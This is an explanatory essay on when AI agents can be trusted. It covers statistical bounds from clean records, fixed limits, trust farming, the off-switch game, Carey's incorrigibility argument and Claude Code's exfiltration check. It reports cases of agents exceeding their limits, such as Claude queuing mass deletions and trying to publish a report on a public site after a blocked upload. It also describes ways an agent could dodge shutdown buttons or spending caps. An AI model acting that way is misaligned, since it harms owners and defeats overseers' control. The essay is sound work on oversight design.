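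If a two-point gain is real, it is cheap. Ten labels at $30 each cost $300, and two extra successes per 100 tasks would mean 20 more over 1,000 tasks, or $15 per extra success.

Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that some circularity remains, because the agent and its judges are the same model. In a separate test on telecom support, the judges that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote gave its failed attempts slightly higher scores on average than its successful ones. With a few expert labels that included some of those failures, an owner could have seen that these judges were unreliable.

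## Why keep fixed limits where the stakes are high?

Under the review rule, an agent needs less human review as its clean record grows, because the record lowers the estimated chance of harm. A *fixed limit* is a rule on what an agent may do that neither its record nor its own reasoning can relax. For example, the owner of the expenses agent might require it to get their approval before paying more than $10,000 or paying any company missing from their list, even after 3,000 good payments in a row.

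Fixed limits waste time if the agent is good, but there are four reasons to accept that. A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Some losses leave no chance to learn from them. An agent can earn trust on small tasks and then abuse it on a large one. And a compromised agent may not recognize when the stakes are high.

### What 3,000 clean actions show

Suppose every action has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record of *n* actions would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

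$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean actions, the bound is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million clean actions.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for more than 30 patients, because the estimate it gives is slightly too high for small numbers.

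A trust score can hide this uncertainty. Under the beta rule, 3,000 good verdicts give a trust of 3001/3002, or 0.9997, even though the same record is compatible with an average of one disaster per 1,000 actions.

One objection is that 0.1% is an upper bound, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that analysts should use everything they know about the risk. The objection is fair, because an owner who put 0.1% into the review rule for every kind of action would review far too many actions.

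But the best estimate depends on what the owner assumes before seeing any data. The beta rule's starting assumption puts the chance of failure on the next action at about 0.033%. Another common neutral assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. If a disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss per action is about $3,300 on the first estimate and $1,700 on the second. To justify a much lower figure, the owner needs evidence from outside the record, such as confirmation that the bank rejects payments to unlisted accounts.

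### Why testing for longer rarely solves this

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing takes for systems like aircraft controls. Suppose the system must have at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

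Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyzed, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

An office agent doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight computer, and it makes far fewer decisions. Butler and Finelli show that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles one input a month. An owner could plausibly run 3 million simulated payments.

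Someone would still have to decide whether each payment was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test. At $2 per check, grading 3 million payments would cost $6 million. An automated evaluator is cheaper, but if it detects only a share *d* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). The database agent that graded its own queries caught about 24% of the wrong ones. At that rate, 3,000 self-grades with no reported failures would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.42%. If an agent detected none of its failures, its grades would provide no bound.

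### Which trials are comparable?

The calculation also requires the past actions to resemble the future ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and stops testing once the bound is low enough. But the basic version assumes that all inputs come independently from the same source. Without test results or further assumptions, no bound below 100% is valid.

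*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the meaning of a clean record can depend on the conditions of use. The paper considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. The goal is to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

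These 40 results are enough for a run of up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

Hidden conditions can make a record even more misleading. Suppose an unknown condition makes every step succeed in 1% of runs, and every step fails in the other 99%. Tests of single steps would show a 1% success rate for each. If the steps were independent, the agent would complete a two-step task about once in 10,000 runs, but it actually does so once in 100. A planted rule that takes effect only when a particular company's name appears would work this way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur and say that the tests don't check this assumption.

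### When there is no next attempt

Learning from outcomes works well when mistakes do little harm. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong night, the owner loses $200 and the agent can check the dates next time. If it publishes customers' medical records, trusting it less afterward won't make the records private again.

The beta rule does nothing to prevent the first disaster, and it lowers trust only slightly afterward. After 3,000 good verdicts, one disaster lowers trust from 0.9997 to 3001/3003, or 0.9993.

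Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to score the harm in each from 0 to 10, with reversibility taken into account. A change to a local scratch file that the user could fully undo scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and an irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, but they show that serious, unrequested harm can get past both kinds of approval.

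One weakness of the argument from irreversibility is that whether an owner can undo an action often depends on the safeguards in place. The owner can restore deleted rows if there is a backup, and can recover a payment if the bank holds it for a day. Making an action reversible is often better than forbidding it, because useful work can continue.

The other weakness of fixed limits is that refusing to act can also be irreversible. If a limit stops the agent from paying an insurance premium before midnight, the company may lose its coverage. So a limit is easiest to justify when stopping keeps both options open, as with a held payment that a person can still release. For actions with a hard deadline, the owner has to compare the possible loss from acting with the possible loss from not acting, and make sure someone is available to decide.

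### Trust earned on small tasks

The men who sold the fake painting on eBay had earned some of their good ratings through honest sales. A reputation system that counts every sale equally lets a seller build a rating on cheap goods and use it to sell something expensive.

The expenses agent could end up in the same position without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose it has correctly handled 200 taxi receipts of about $40 each, and a $40,000 invoice arrives. The beta rule gives the invoice the same trust as the next taxi receipt, 201/202 or 0.995. But the agent has handled only $8,000 in total, and its record contains no evidence that it can spot a forged invoice.

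One remedy is to make trust depend on what is at stake. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, criticizes models of cooperation in which every interaction is identical, since real favors differ in cost. He simulated agents that deliver packages and can ask each other for help. An agent agrees to help with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(C-\beta C_{\text{avg}}-B)/\tau}}$$

where *C* is the cost of the favor and *C*avg is the average cost of the agent's tasks. The balance *B* is what the agent has gained from the other party's help so far, minus what it has spent on helping them. The constant β sets how generous the agent is towards strangers, and τ sets how sharply its willingness falls as the cost rises.

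With an average cost of 2, a balance of 10, and Sen's values of 0.5 for β and 0.75 for τ, the agent is almost certain to grant a favor that costs 1. The chance falls to one half for a favor that costs 11, and to about 6 in a million for one that costs 20. Small favors still add up, but an agent that wants to exploit the system has to give roughly as much help as it hopes to take.

Generosity towards strangers also matters. With β at 0.5, Sen's helpful agents did better than selfish ones, which took help but never gave any, until about 80% of the agents were selfish. With β at 2, the selfish agents did better in every mix of agents he tried.

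Another remedy is to cut trust faster than it grows. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, the documentation for a commercial product that supervises AI agents, describes a trust score that starts at 0.5, rises by 0.01 after each success and falls by 0.05 after each violation. The stated aim is to prevent "trust farming", in which an agent quickly completes many low-risk actions to build up trust for a single high-risk one.

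The penalty is too small to do this alone. Fifty easy successes raise the score from 0.5 to its maximum of 1. One violation lowers it to 0.95, and five easy successes restore it. On average, the score rises as long as fewer than one action in six is a violation. The rule works against an agent that misbehaves often, but the penalty is the same however serious the violation, and it comes after the damage.

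Nomotic has other safeguards, including separate scores for different kinds of risk and a gradual return of trust to 0.5 when an agent is idle. By default, trust can shift the main decision score by at most 10% in either direction. This cap resembles a fixed limit because it restricts how much a good record can affect a decision.

The owner could also keep a separate record for large payments. This is sensible, but the record would stay short because large payments are rare. Ten large payments without a mistake give an upper bound of 26% on the mistake rate. A cap on payments doesn't require a long record, but it should also apply to daily totals. Otherwise, the agent could split the $40,000 into eighty payments of $500.

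### The off-switch game

An agent can also be wrong about whether the stakes are high. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If Claude had decided which of its own actions were serious enough to flag, it might not have flagged these.

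A compromised agent relies on its compromised judgment to assess the stakes of an action as well as its own success, so it may see no reason to ask a person first.

One hope is that a well-designed agent would want to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this is true. In the game, a robot considering an action can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure how much the action is worth to her. Being off is worth 0.

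Suppose the action is a payment, worth 10 if it is correct and −30 if it goes to the wrong company. The table shows the agent's expected value from acting and from waiting, given its confidence and how often the human decides wrongly.

| Agent's belief that the payment is correct | Act now | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

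Acting gives the unsure agent an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits for a human who is never wrong, she allows the correct payments and stops the rest, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than from acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of waiting is

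$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

where *U* is the value of the action to the human. In the example, this is the smaller of 8 and 6. The robot gains by waiting because her decision tells it something that it doesn't know.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. The unsure agent should still wait unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. The confident agent should act once her error rate exceeds 0.3%, because it expects her to block more good payments than bad ones.

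Sometimes an agent is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also show that designers can't just make an agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with too little confidence in its estimates does less useful work. And they warn that if the agent has another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants that way, and then decide for itself.

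### When the agent's model is wrong

The confident agent in the table may have good reasons for its confidence, or someone may have planted a rule that the company is a trusted supplier. The agent does the same calculation in both cases and acts. If the payment really had an 80% chance of being correct, acting would be worth 2 on average instead of 7.3.

Carey (2017) makes this objection with his own small game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake flips a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

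The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the human would be better off without the robot.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. If the robot can decide whether to obey the button, adding it makes no difference, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot does something else. She then earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

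Hard-coding fails if the robot can get around the button. In another version of the game, the faulty robot avoids the situation where the button works, and the large loss returns. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down all the time. A reward equal to what the robot would get by continuing is fragile, because a tiny benefit from avoiding the button would change its choice.

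He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that people can verify, rather than on a flawless description of everything the agent values. The agent should also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He thinks this design is possible within the same theory but doesn't provide one.

The expenses agent can ignore a spending cap written in its instructions, just as it could ignore a shutdown button. It can't ignore a cap enforced by the bank, which is closer to Carey's hard-coded shutdown, but it could get around that cap by using a second bank account that has none.

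Later work has narrowed the conditions for deference. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that guarantee that this kind of agent shuts down when it should. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed. An owner who has just found a strange payment on a bank statement may know something the agent doesn't, so the guarantee wouldn't apply in the case where the owner needs it most. (The agent might still shut down, but the proof no longer ensures it.)

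*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that maximize a single sum of rewards. It considers a class of environments where such agents can shut themselves down or permanently rewrite their own rewards. No single reward function makes an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction throughout that class. This is a reason to keep a limit separate from the goals that an agent weighs against each other.

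*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues consider an agent's ability to ignore a mistaken shutdown order an advantage, while Carey considers it a flaw. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Paul Christiano's suggestion that deference might not have to come from this kind of reasoning. Training that rewards deference and penalizes attempts to avoid shutdown might instead make it a stable habit.

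These games are very simple, and today's agents don't calculate expected values in this way. But the weakness Carey describes doesn't depend on the details of his game. Any agent that defers only when it sees a reason to will fail to defer if that reason is hidden from it. A limit should therefore depend on something the agent doesn't judge, such as the amount in the bank's own records.

### What Claude Code's check never approves

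Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets outside the user's control. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add similar rules, which apply even when one of their users asks for the action. Auto mode also ignores a user's earlier permission rules if they are broad enough to let the agent run any code.

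Before the agent uploads code to a shared repository, the check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's opinion of where the data is going. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

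The rule forbids all exfiltration, but the check can only block exfiltration that it recognizes. Apollo Research's artificial attacks included attempts to steal data, and even the strengthened check missed 7% of all the attacks. Blocking all outside network connections would be more reliable, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use). Its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were working through a stream of mostly routine prompts. Someone who reviews only a few important changes can give each one more attention, though Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether such reviewers do better.

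### The hard constraints in Claude's constitution

Anthropic also sets limits through Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training to describe how its models should behave. In most of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment, but it also lists *hard constraints*, things Claude should never do. Anthropic's example in the introduction is providing significant help with a bioweapons attack. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must also not "kill or disempower" humanity.

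The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic has kept strict rules to a minimum because it thinks models handle new situations better if they understand the reasons behind a principle. The company also thinks rigid rules can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions might come to care more about following procedure than about helping the person.

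Anthropic gives a different reason for the constitution's requirement that Claude not undermine human oversight. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says current models may have false beliefs, flawed values or too little context, so people need to be able to correct them. This also supports hard constraints, because the same faults could lead a model to justify a catastrophic exception. Helping with a bioweapons attack and disempowering humanity are also clear cases of harm that might be impossible to undo.

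Anthropic's constitution says that the company explains its constraints because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning". ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* is skeptical and treats this as an invitation to argue. That would be a serious problem if Claude had to agree before obeying, but the word "ideally" suggests that it doesn't have to.

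A more important weakness is that the model learns a hard constraint and must apply it itself, whereas Claude Code's check is separate from the agent it supervises. If Claude doesn't realize that a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions is part of a weapons project, the constraint won't take effect, however firmly Claude holds it. Hard constraints protect best against persuasion, so a developer also needs a separate check for harm the model may not recognize.

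### What limits cost

Fixed limits will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a supplier is about to shut down a company's servers over an unpaid bill of $12,000, and the owner is on a plane. The $10,000 cap then causes the kind of loss it was meant to prevent, whereas an agent with good judgment would have paid. No one can foresee every such case when writing a rule.

Even without an emergency, an agent that always asks permission can do worse than one that sometimes acts alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the human reasons without error but doesn't know everything the agent knows. The agent has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running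 the code is worth in each.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average result of 1. If the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

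The example also suggests a way to reduce the loss. If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would run it only when it matched her computer, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss. This assumes that asking her has no downside. If the agent is compromised, the information also has to reach her by another route.

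People are also tempted to turn limits off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the system to stop asking about shell commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. A hard limit may create the same pressure, since a user can avoid Claude Code's ban on exfiltration by leaving auto mode, which also removes other protections.

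These drawbacks are a good reason to keep limits few and narrow. If the $10,000 cap delays 5 of the agent's 1,000 monthly payments, and each delay wastes $25 of work, the cap costs $125 a month. It pays for itself if it prevents one $40,000 loss about every 27 years. A $50 cap that stopped half of all payments would cost $12,500 a month, and the owner would probably soon remove it. To handle the server emergency, the owner could name a deputy who can approve payments above the cap, which is safer than letting the agent decide what counts as an emergency.

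### Who can change a limit?

The people who write the limits make mistakes too. In a passage of the constitution quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that parts of its current thinking will probably "look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect" and that it intends to keep revising the document.

People can still revise a limit that the agent cannot change, and the agent can take part in the revision. thezvi wants Anthropic to commit to asking the latest Claude Opus model about every change to the constitution, and to saying so publicly if it overrides the model's view. The agent could then point out a bad rule without having the power to remove it.

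An agent's argument can be a reason to review a limit, but it shouldn't be enough to relax one. If the expenses agent argues convincingly that its cap should be $50,000, the owner can check its claims about suppliers and late fees. A compromised agent might argue just as convincingly, so the evidence for raising the cap has to come from a source other than the agent.

Any change to the cap also has to bypass the agent. If the agent can edit the file that holds the cap, or can pass on a message that the owner has raised it, a planted instruction can get the cap raised the same way. The owner should change the cap at the bank, with a login that the agent doesn't have.

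A longer clean record is usually a poor reason to relax a limit on rare disasters, because another 1,000 good payments only lower the upper bound from 0.1% to 0.075%. A change that makes the worst case less bad is a better reason. If the bank starts holding large payments for a day and notifying the owner, a mistaken $20,000 payment can be reversed, and the owner can raise the cap without trusting the agent more.
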